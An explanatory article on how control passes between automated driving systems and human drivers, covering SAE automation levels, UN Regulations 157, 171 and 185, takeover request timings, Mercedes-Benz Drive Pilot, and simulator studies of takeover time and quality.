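# Handover of control between automated driving systems and human drivers

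## Who is driving, and what it means to pass control

Some cars can do all of the driving for part of a journey, usually on a motorway, and a human drives the rest. Control therefore has to pass between the car and the human while the car is moving. Engineers call this a handover, a takeover or a transition of control, and it may have to happen within seconds.

Control of a car can change in four ways during one commute. A driver joins slow, dense motorway traffic and switches on a system built for jams. The car steers, brakes and monitors the road while she reads a message on the centre screen. Ten minutes later the jam clears. The system cannot drive at open-road speeds, so it issues a takeover request, a signal that she must resume driving, and she takes the wheel. At the next jam she switches the system on again. This time she looks up, sees a ladder sliding off the van ahead and brakes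 before the system reacts. Her braking is an override, a driver's input that takes priority over an active system. Near her exit she is driving by hand and looking over her shoulder for a gap when the car in front stops. In an emergency intervention, her car brakes hard by itself and returns control to her a moment later.

Control passes from the driver to the vehicle when she switches the system on and when the car brakes for her. It returns to her after the takeover request and when she overrides the system. These four changes also differ in how far each side takes part. Switching on and taking over are agreed exchanges in which both sides have something to do. An override requires only that the system give way, and an emergency intervention requires nothing from the driver, who may not have seen the danger. Much of the argument over how far a system should decide for itself concerns these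 one-sided changes and a case that did not arise in the commute, in which the driver never answers the takeover request.

### The driving task and the levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an engineers' association, wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, recognising and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people. Choosing a destination or a route is not part of the task, so someone who only types in an address is not performing it.

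An operational design domain is the set of conditions a manufacturer designs a system to handle, such as road type, speed, weather, time of day and sometimes clear lane markings. The commuter's system was designed for slow motorway traffic, so she had to take over once the jam cleared. The edge of a domain can be blurred. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that depends on visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they are obscured. For a short distance it can use a digital map or follow the car ahead, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it issues a takeover request. The software determines when that point has been reached, so even in an ordinary handover the system has some control over when the human must return.

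SAE International sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typical human driver could). Handover mostly concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in what the human must still do.

At Level 2, an assistance system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the human driver must supervise at all times. The driver watches the traffic, judges whether the system should be on, and takes over the whole driving task immediately when necessary. The driver must not wait for an alert, because the system may never detect the problem.

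Level 3 is the lowest level at which a vehicle has an automated driving system, which performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is active. The human becomes the fallback user, who may stop watching the road but must remain able to drive and must respond to a takeover request. SAE International calls this state receptivity and compares it to noticing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Receptivity also covers obvious vehicle faults, so if a tyre bursts and the car pulls to one side, the fallback user should act even without a request. After a request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Once the fallback user has taken over, she decides whether to drive on or stop the car.

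A Level 4 system also handles the fallback within its domain, so the human is a passenger while it is active and may sleep. A Level 4 motorway system would still alert her before her exit, since someone has to drive the rest of the way, but if she slept through the alert, the system would bring the car to a safe stop. Systems at Levels 2 and 3 switch off immediately when the human asks, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until it has finished a tight curve or left a convoy whose gaps are too small for a human driver.

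An automation level applies to the active feature rather than the whole car, so the common phrase "Level 3 car" is misleading. One car may offer Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 3 on the next. The driver's duties can therefore change several times in a trip while the seat, wheel and view stay the same. This can cause mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about whether, or how much, the system is driving. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving. It says this confusion leads some drivers to over-trust the systems and others to switch them off and lose the safety benefit.

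Manufacturers assign a level according to how they intend a feature to work, and that intention determines the human's role. It is therefore also a misreading to treat a level as a description of what people actually do. SAE International still counts a person who has improperly fallen asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 system drives as the fallback user.

Automatic emergency braking is classified as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. Under this classification, the commuter whose car braked for her remained the driver throughout, although she was not controlling the brakes for a second or so.

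### Four things a handover can move

That second or so is hard to describe with the word "control". SAE International strongly discourages the everyday use of the word, partly because it has different meanings in law and engineering, and partly because saying that a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that she has lost all authority. The warning is fair, because in ordinary speech the word covers at least four things that research on human-machine cooperation treats separately.

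Ability is having the skill, the view of the situation and the time needed to act at this moment. Authority is what the design permits the driver and the system each to do, including whether either may change how the work is divided. Actual control is the loop of perceiving, choosing and acting that moves the car. Responsibility is a duty that someone holds beforehand and has to answer for afterwards. A machine cannot answer for anything, so its share of responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. How courts divide that share is a separate legal matter.

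Nobody should have authority to do what they are unable to do, or responsibility for what they had no authority or ability to influence. A design that held the human fully responsible while the machine did all the driving would break this rule completely. Smaller breaches are common and tend to occur during handovers, because ability, authority, control and responsibility do not all transfer at the same time.

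When the jam clears, the commuter has been reading for ten minutes and the takeover request sounds. The timings in this example are invented but plausible. She already has the authority to drive, since she could have taken the wheel at any point, but her duty to take over begins with the request. Two seconds later she grips the wheel and steers, the system disengages, and she has actual control. She has not yet checked her mirrors, though, and does not know that a motorcycle is coming up on her left. If she needs another five seconds to understand the traffic around her, then during that time she has the authority, the duty and actual control, but is less able to drive than the system she replaced.

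In the emergency on the slip road, by contrast, the commuter loses the ability to control the car because there is no time for a human to react, and the braking system takes actual control. She keeps her authority if the design lets her override the intervention, so for that moment she is allowed to do something she cannot do well. Designers have sometimes knowingly accepted this mismatch because the law required that a driver could always override the system.

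The driver has a belief about who is driving, and the software stores its own record of this. When the two differ, the driver and the system may both steer at once, or neither may steer. If both steer, the conflict is unpleasant but can end with the system yielding. It is more dangerous if neither steers, and a driver who wrongly thinks the system is still on can cause this by doing nothing.

### Why the human gets the hardest moments

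The gap between holding the controls and being able to use them was familiar in industry long before it reached cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it for operators of automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who regard the human as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate, which form an arbitrary collection, and gets little support for doing them.

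The operator usually keeps two duties, watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially the sense of how much to do and when. In studies Bainbridge cited of plant operators making a simple adjustment, experienced operators reached the new setting smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the process oscillate around it. An experienced operator who has spent months only watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

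Operators also need to know the present situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this and must act on minimal information.

Watching the automation is no easier. Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Better automation gives the operator less to see and less practice. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

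Her two duties closely match two of the levels. At Level 2 the driver must watch the system, and at Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch but must still be ready to take over. The same worry appears in the introduction to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rule for Level 2 systems, which says that the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. Level 4 removes both duties inside the domain, though a person who rarely drives by hand may still be out of practice when the motorway ends.

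It is less clear how well the argument applies to driving. Bainbridge collected no data on drivers. Most people whose car drives itself in traffic jams still drive by hand for the rest of the trip, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of an operator who only watches. Many takeover requests are also routine, such as those made when a jam clears, and don't involve a fault. However, a fallback user may have only a few seconds to understand the situation, while operators starting a shift at a manually run plant might allow a quarter of an hour or more. For cars, lack of time seems a more serious problem than loss of skill, at least while drivers still get regular practice.

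Her remedies are also relevant to cars. She wrote that a process should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wrote, a reliable automatic response is necessary, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A car falls between these cases because it can stop far more easily than an aircraft, but is itself a hazard when stationary in a motorway lane.

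### The main rules

The vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers two relevant international agreements. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries approve vehicle types against shared UN Regulations and recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations, which take effect only when countries write them into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. China's standard is national law.

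| Rule | Scope | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79 | Steering equipment, including steering that the vehicle commands automatically | In force since 1988 | In force, with later amendments |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping systems (Level 3) | In force since January 2021 | In force, with later amendments |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver control assistance systems (Level 2) | In force since 22 September 2024 | In force; new amendments adopted June 2026 |
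| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) | Adopted in Geneva 24 June 2026 | Draft; due in force about 30 January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems | Same subject, for countries in the 1998 Agreement | Adopted 24 June 2026 | Established; awaits national law |
| GB 44721-2026 (China) | Level 3 and 4 systems in passenger and freight vehicles | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Final text public; mandatory |

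Published accounts disagree about when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it roughly one month after the June vote, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July supports January. Countries have six months from that date to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. Until then it is legally still a draft, although the June vote settled its text.

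The older rules remain alongside it, and they overlap. A steering function already approved under Regulation 79 stays outside Regulation 171 unless the manufacturer declares it part of a Level 2 assistance system. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the June session also adopted 92 amendments to adapt existing UN Regulations to automated vehicles, including some without driver's controls.

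China helped lead the drafting of the Global Technical Regulation, and its own national standard goes further. China's industry ministry, quoted in Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026), said the standard covers the global rule's core technical content and adds more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, including on how users learn to operate the systems. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported, when the final text came out in September, that the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024.

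## The handover protocol: giving control to the system and getting it back

Regulation 157 sets out an agreed handover step by step, from when the driver switches the system on to when she takes back control. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorway-type roads. The original version, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), applied only to passenger cars and capped their speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited the systems to traffic jams. The amended text in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), in force since January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h and added buses and goods vehicles. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a safe stop. The timings and paragraph numbers here come from the 2023 text.

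### Switching on

The system must be off each time the driver starts the car, and she can activate it only by deliberately using a dedicated control. Paragraph 6.2.3 adds several conditions. The driver must be in her seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check, have no fault that affects safe operation and have a working data recorder. The weather and the road must be suitable for the system, and the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between opposing traffic. If the system is unavailable when she tries to activate it, the car must show her that it is unavailable.

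Automated driving therefore starts only if the driver requests it and the system accepts. When the system later requests that the driver take back control, she can take over or leave the request unanswered, but she cannot decline it.

The same conditions apply throughout the drive. If one is no longer met, the system must normally issue a takeover request at once. For example, a request is triggered if the driver unbuckles her seat belt, leaves her seat for more than a second, or if the monitoring system judges her to be unavailable.

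While the system is driving, it must display a constant signal with two parts. One is a symbol of a steering wheel or a vehicle, marked "A" or "AUTO" or in a standard form. The other is an indication the driver can see from the corner of her eye, such as a lit strip on the steering wheel rim. She needs this because she may be watching a film on the centre screen and have no reason to look at the instruments.

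### What triggers a request

The amount of warning depends on how far ahead the system can know that it will need the driver.

A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit on the driver's route. The regulation requires the system to issue its request early enough that the car could complete a safe stop before the exit if the driver never responded. The driver therefore gets the full transition period plus the time the car would need to brake to a stop, and a manufacturer may provide an earlier warning.

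An unplanned event is one the system cannot foresee on a particular trip, although such events are very likely to happen. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. A fixed warning distance would not work because rain may build up over several kilometres, while a mattress can fall into the lane suddenly.

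A failure also requires an immediate takeover request. The ordinary timings still apply to most failures, but in a severe one, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the system may begin a safe stop immediately. The driver may then get no useful warning, although the system must still aim to let her take over safely. Manufacturers must declare in advance which faults they treat as severe, and a single failed sensor does not normally count.

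If the falling load puts the car at imminent risk of a collision, a takeover request is too slow. The system must brake or swerve by itself, and it carries on driving once the danger has passed.

### From the request to the driver's resumption

A takeover request begins with a visual signal and at least one other signal, which may be a sound or a vibration. The display shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the indicator at the edge of the driver's vision also changes, perhaps by flashing slowly or changing colour. The warning must escalate within four seconds. By then it must also include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or short jerks of the brakes, unless the car is stationary. The stronger warning continues until the request ends.

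The system must keep driving during the takeover request, because the fallback user may not have her hands on the wheel or be aware of the traffic around her. It may slow the car, but it normally must not stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it, because stopping in a motorway lane would endanger the people behind.

Smaller provisions make the handover easier for the driver. The system should not begin a routine lane change if it has determined that a takeover request will occur during the manoeuvre. It must also be able to run the wipers, demister and lights, so that the driver can see out when she takes over.

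Films, games and other activities on the vehicle's own displays must stop automatically when the takeover request begins or the system switches off, whichever comes first. This removes a distraction and also warns the driver, because the film or game she is looking at disappears. The rule has no effect on a phone, laptop or book.

A takeover request ends only when the driver switches the system off or a safe stop begins. The system cannot withdraw the request, even if the rain that prompted it has eased. This can be inconvenient, but it spares the driver from having to work out, while reaching for the wheel, whether she still needs to take over.

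The driver can resume control in several ways. She can use the off control, which must resist accidental presses, for instance by requiring two in a row, and must ensure that she is steering when the system turns off. She can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. During a takeover request, she only needs to take hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that she is attentive. It may do so by detecting that she is looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors, or that her head movements are directed mainly at driving. These checks cannot show whether she is aware of the traffic around her.

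Once the system is off, paragraph 6.2.6 forbids the car from switching automatically to any other function that keeps steering or controlling speed, such as lane centring. This is probably to prevent mode confusion, since a driver who feels the car holding its lane might think it is still driving itself. A corrective steering function may fade out while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking and stability control stay on.

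If the driver does not respond, the system begins a safe stop, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

### The timeline at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second. The table shows the case where the driver never responds to the takeover request. The car holds its speed during the request, begins a safe stop at the earliest normal moment and brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), the most a safe stop should ordinarily use.

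| Time after the request | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Warning starts; films and other activities on the car's displays stop; the system keeps driving |
| 4 s | 144 m | Latest point at which the warning must escalate |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest point at which a safe stop may normally begin |
| About 19 s | About 524 m | Car at a standstill |

The final row is calculated from the regulation's braking limit. A manufacturer may choose gentler braking, and the regulation sets an earliest time for the safe stop but no latest time. At 2 m/s², the car would stop about 28 seconds and 687 metres after the request.

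The table gives a rough minimum distance for a planned exit. A car holding 130 km/h would have to issue its request at least 524 metres before the point it could not pass, and earlier if it needed time to move onto the hard shoulder. A car that slowed during the request could issue it later.

Unplanned events are harder, because the system cannot detect obstacles ten seconds ahead. To operate at 130 km/h, it must be able to detect objects at least 150 metres away. If it first detects a stationary lorry at that range and does not brake, the vehicle will hit the lorry in about 4.2 seconds, less than half of the driver's ten seconds.

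The regulation requires the system to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help. Its table of detection ranges assumes braking at 5 m/s², which takes about 130 metres from this speed. That leaves roughly 20 metres, or half a second, to recognise the lorry and apply the brakes. A driver looking up from a film could not help in that time. The ten seconds are therefore how long the system must keep driving, and braking for any obstacle, before it stops waiting for her to take over.

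Because the limits are set in seconds, the distance a car travels within them grows with its speed. The 2021 text already included the four-second limit on escalation, and a car at the maximum speed then permitted would have travelled 67 metres before the stronger warning. At 130 km/h it can travel more than twice as far. How much of the ten seconds a driver needs has to be measured, and it depends heavily on what she was doing before.

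### Regulation 185 and the safety case

The draft Regulation 185 has a much wider scope. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and is not confined to motorways. Its requirements apply to features, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines as applications of an automated driving system designed for use within a particular operational design domain.

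*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two types of ADS feature. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user who takes over when asked, while an ADSF-2 feature is designed to operate without one. The two types correspond roughly to Level 3 and to Levels 4 and 5. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a stop.

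SAE International pointed out in an April 2026 proposal for the official guidance that an ADSF-2 feature may still have a human user on board (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Handovers can therefore still happen with ADSF-2, for instance at a motorway exit. Under the same proposal, both types must aim to stop in a safe, legal place after leaving their domain.

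The evidence that manufacturers must provide also differs. Regulation 157 already requires them to explain and document many of their design choices, but it also sets fixed limits and track tests. Regulation 185 puts more weight on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In March 2026, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the UN vehicle-rules forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

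In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The sponsors argue that the existing text does not clearly define when a deactivation started by the system begins, and they want to make clear that an early notice telling the user to prepare does not count as the start.

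Other amendments would require a visual warning and a sound or vibration, with a stronger warning if the user is slow to re-engage. The vehicle would have to suspend activities it offers only while driving itself, though music and navigation could continue. If the user did not re-engage in time, the feature would have to abandon the transfer and stop the vehicle. These steps closely resemble those in Regulation 157, but the summaries don't specify any of the times in seconds. The user must re-engage within "an expected time", and the transfer fails when the "time available for transition" has expired.

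The sponsors also want a gradual transfer, which Regulation 157 mostly lacks. The system would reduce its steering and braking as the user took over, and could increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.

Regulators have also not settled whether an automated feature may hand over to an assistance system instead of to a driver working alone. Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing this in December 2025, in a document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. GlobalAutoRegs records that the drafting group has since put such transitions on its list for later work. Assisted driving would keep the car in its lane while the driver readjusted to driving, but she would have to supervise a Level 2 system, which may miss a hazard, when she has only just begun to look at the road.

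None of this is likely to be settled quickly. The group in charge of the next phase will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. Guidance on interpreting the existing text is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). By then the regulation should have been in force for several weeks.

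### Fixed or flexible timings

Regulation 157 already combines the two approaches. It requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition, which calls for judgement, and also sets a minimum wait of ten seconds before a safe stop may normally begin. Manufacturers may give the driver longer, so the dispute is mainly over whether the rules should set a minimum.

An approval authority can easily check a fixed minimum of ten seconds on a test track, and a manufacturer cannot shorten it to make a system more convenient or to suit weaker hardware. Drivers who switch to another make of car can also expect at least the same grace period.

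The case for flexibility is that no single warning time suits every handover. Ten seconds may be ample for a driver glancing at a message but too short for one absorbed in difficult work. A minimum chosen for motorways may make little sense for a shuttle bus at 20 km/h, and Regulation 185 has to cover both. A car with good maps might give several minutes' notice of an exit, which would make a ten-second rule irrelevant there. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, favoured performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments on the draft global rule.

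A minimum wait can also do harm. If a fault triggers a takeover request but doesn't count as severe, Regulation 157 requires the system to wait ten seconds before it begins a safe stop, even where stopping sooner would be safer. The system can slow down in the meantime, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

Flexible rules, however, work only if authorities can assess manufacturers' claims well. If a manufacturer argues that six seconds are enough, the authority has to judge the experiments and assumptions behind that figure, and two authorities may reach different conclusions. The assessment procedures are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, as well as assessment provisions that match no requirement.

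The case for keeping a minimum time seems stronger for motorway systems with a fallback user. These systems have to be able to drive and brake by themselves throughout the request anyway, so waiting usually has little downside. The regulation already makes an exception for severe failures, and regulators could widen it to other faults where waiting is dangerous. A safety case could justify more than the minimum for higher speeds or more absorbing activities. The argument for ten seconds is much weaker for slow urban vehicles.

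### Drive Pilot and the Level 3 market

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first system to gain approval under Regulation 157, in December 2021. It went on sale in Germany the following May, in the S-Class and the electric EQS. At first it worked at up to 60 km/h. A version introduced in 2025 works at up to 95 km/h on German motorways when the car is following other traffic in the right-hand lane.

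The sequence follows the regulation closely. When conditions are suitable, white lights appear by the control buttons on the steering wheel. The driver presses a button and the lights turn turquoise, which BMW also uses to show that its Level 3 system is driving. She may then watch a film or browse the internet on the centre display. When the system signals that she must take over, the lights turn red and she has ten seconds to do so, with warnings that become more urgent. At 95 km/h the car covers about 264 metres in that time. If she does not respond, the car brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights flashing, places an emergency call and unlocks the doors so that rescuers can reach her.

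Few other Level 3 cars have reached customers. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons with a traffic-jam system in Japan from 2021, and BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in Germany from 2024, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. According to press reports soon afterwards, BMW was also dropping Level 3 from the revised 7 Series. Unless the companies have since reversed these decisions, European buyers in late 2026 will find these systems mainly in used cars and remaining stock.

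Both makers have shifted their focus to more capable Level 2 systems, which can work on more roads but give drivers no guaranteed time to take over.

China's industry ministry granted two conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025, but neither put a car on general sale. One allowed a Deepal saloon from Changan to drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h. The other allowed an Arcfox saloon from BAIC to do so on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Both approvals limited use to designated roads and named operating companies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new national standard requires a Level 3 system to stop safely if the fallback user fails to take over, and applies to new vehicle types at first and to all types from 1 July 2028.

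## How long drivers need to take back control, and how well they do it

Regulation 157 normally gives a fallback user at least ten seconds before the car begins a safe stop. Researchers have tried to measure how much of that time drivers need, mostly by distracting people in driving simulators and then asking them to take over. On average, people steer or brake within about three seconds. They take longer to drive steadily again, and a few people respond far more slowly than the rest.

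### Takeover time, time budget and takeover quality

Takeover time is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. Because gripping the steering wheel moves it slightly, researchers need a threshold for what counts as deliberate. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, used a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal, and many later researchers have used the same thresholds.

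The time budget runs from the request to the moment when the human must be in control. In many experiments, an obstacle blocks the lane, and the budget is the time the car would take to reach it at its present speed. A driver who does nothing within that time crashes, but if a driver exceeds the ten seconds allowed by Regulation 157, the car stops safely. A seven-second budget in a simulator is therefore not directly comparable to the regulation's ten seconds.

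The takeover buffer is the time budget minus the takeover time. A driver who has seven seconds and starts to steer after three has four seconds left to avoid the obstacle.

Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car after the request. Researchers have no agreed measure of it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and identified 38 indicators, including the hardest braking, the sharpest steering and the driver's own rating of the experience. A common indicator is minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car closing at 20 metres a second on an obstacle 40 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. The lowest value during the takeover shows how near the driver came to a crash. It can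 mislead on its own, because a driver who brakes violently can have a high minimum time to collision with the obstacle ahead while endangering the car behind.

Getting hands back on the wheel achieves much less than any of these. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. If drivers reach for the wheel just as quickly in every kind of traffic, a quick reach is little evidence that they have understood the traffic.

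### Five seconds or seven

Many researchers use seven seconds as a standard time budget, often citing an experiment by Gold and colleagues. The experiment put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, where an automated system drove them along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The participants did a visual search task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers told them the system was flawless and did not need watching.

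After about 14 minutes, the takeover request sounded just as the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a crash. Half of the drivers had five seconds (about 167 metres) before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven (about 233 metres). The next lane was free. Thirteen other employees encountered the same crash while driving manually, without a warning. The researchers excluded four drivers of automated cars whose attention the crash had caught, leaving 15 with five seconds and 13 with seven.

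| Average result | Five seconds | Seven seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers with less time acted sooner and generally drove worse. In the five-second group, three people made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a second crash. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of time pressure.

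The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving. In both automated groups, they were two to three times as high as for manual drivers, and well above the 4 m/s² that a safe stop should ordinarily use. The comparison included only five manual drivers in the five-second condition and eight in the seven-second one. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant.

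Gold and colleagues concluded that the effects of automation were still visible when drivers had seven seconds to take over, so their study does not show that seven seconds is enough. A car may not be able to give even that much warning of an unexpected obstacle, since at 130 km/h it travels 253 metres in seven seconds, well beyond the regulation's 150-metre minimum detection range.

### How long steering takes to settle

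Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied the minute after the handover. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where an automated system held 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway with gentle curves. The system switched itself off every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. Each time, the driver steered for about a minute before the system came back on.

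After both kinds of handover, drivers made few steering corrections for about the first ten seconds, then a burst of exaggerated ones. Their steering became steady only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the system had switched off because they were looking away, they took 15 to 20 seconds to refocus on the road ahead, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. Their gaze was steadier after the regular six-minute handovers, which they could expect.

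This does not prove that drivers need a 40-second time budget. The automation switched off and the driver had to take over at once, whereas Regulation 157 requires the system to keep driving during the request. The look-away condition also returned control when the driver was known to be inattentive, which is about the worst possible moment. The analysis compared the two handovers only with each other, not with people who had been driving by hand throughout, so some of the early unsteadiness may be normal for anyone who starts to steer at motorway speed.

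Other research suggests that drivers can regain basic control sooner. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, a study of longer and shorter handovers from traffic-jam systems, summarises earlier findings that drivers can stabilise a car within a few seconds in simple traffic, while tactical decisions, such as whether to change lanes, benefit from more time. The difference between a few seconds and 40 seconds is probably due largely to how strictly researchers define stability and how much warning drivers get.

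The feel of the steering can also be a problem. Electronic Specifier's *Human steering behaviour in autonomous cars* describes a test-track study of 22 drivers in which the transition could be rough when certain driving conditions had changed since they last held the wheel. A driver who switches on the system in a slow traffic jam and takes over at a higher speed might have this difficulty even if she has watched the road throughout.

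Merat and colleagues' drivers could have passed Regulation 157's check for an attentive driver holding the wheel well before their steering settled.

### When drivers can choose their moment

Many handovers, such as those before a motorway exit, involve no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied these in a simulator at the University of Southampton. Each of 26 drivers made one trip reading a newspaper and another monitoring the system, and was under no time pressure when asked to take over. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading.

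Drivers who take the longest to take back control may have been able to respond sooner. A driver with no obstacle ahead can reasonably put down the newspaper, check the mirrors and wait for a gap in the traffic before taking over.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) then compared simulator results with real driving. The simulator group again had 26 people and almost exactly the same range of times, so these were probably the same people. The road group had 12 drivers, who used Autopilot, a Level 2 assistance system, in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. An experimenter in the back triggered the requests, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

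| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Longest time | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took back control about a second and a half faster on the road than in the simulator. This may be because the danger was real, but the groups also differed in other ways. The road drivers had taken extra training for insurance purposes and remained responsible for supervising the car. They could switch Autopilot off with the brake, the wheel or a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. Both times were measured to the moment the system changed mode, which is not quite the same as the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

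Eriksson and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, which they took as strong evidence that simulators reproduce the pattern of road times even if the times themselves differ. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because they sorted each group's times from shortest to longest before comparing them, and any two sorted lists tend to correlate strongly. It shows that both groups had many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator would be slow on the road.

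### What makes people faster or slower

Single experiments are small, so *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of them, with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. Group averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the highest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

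When an experiment tested people under two conditions that differed in only one way, the researchers could estimate the effect of that difference. The table gives the average change in takeover time. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer experiments.

| Difference between conditions | Change |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task* | +1.19 s |
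| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

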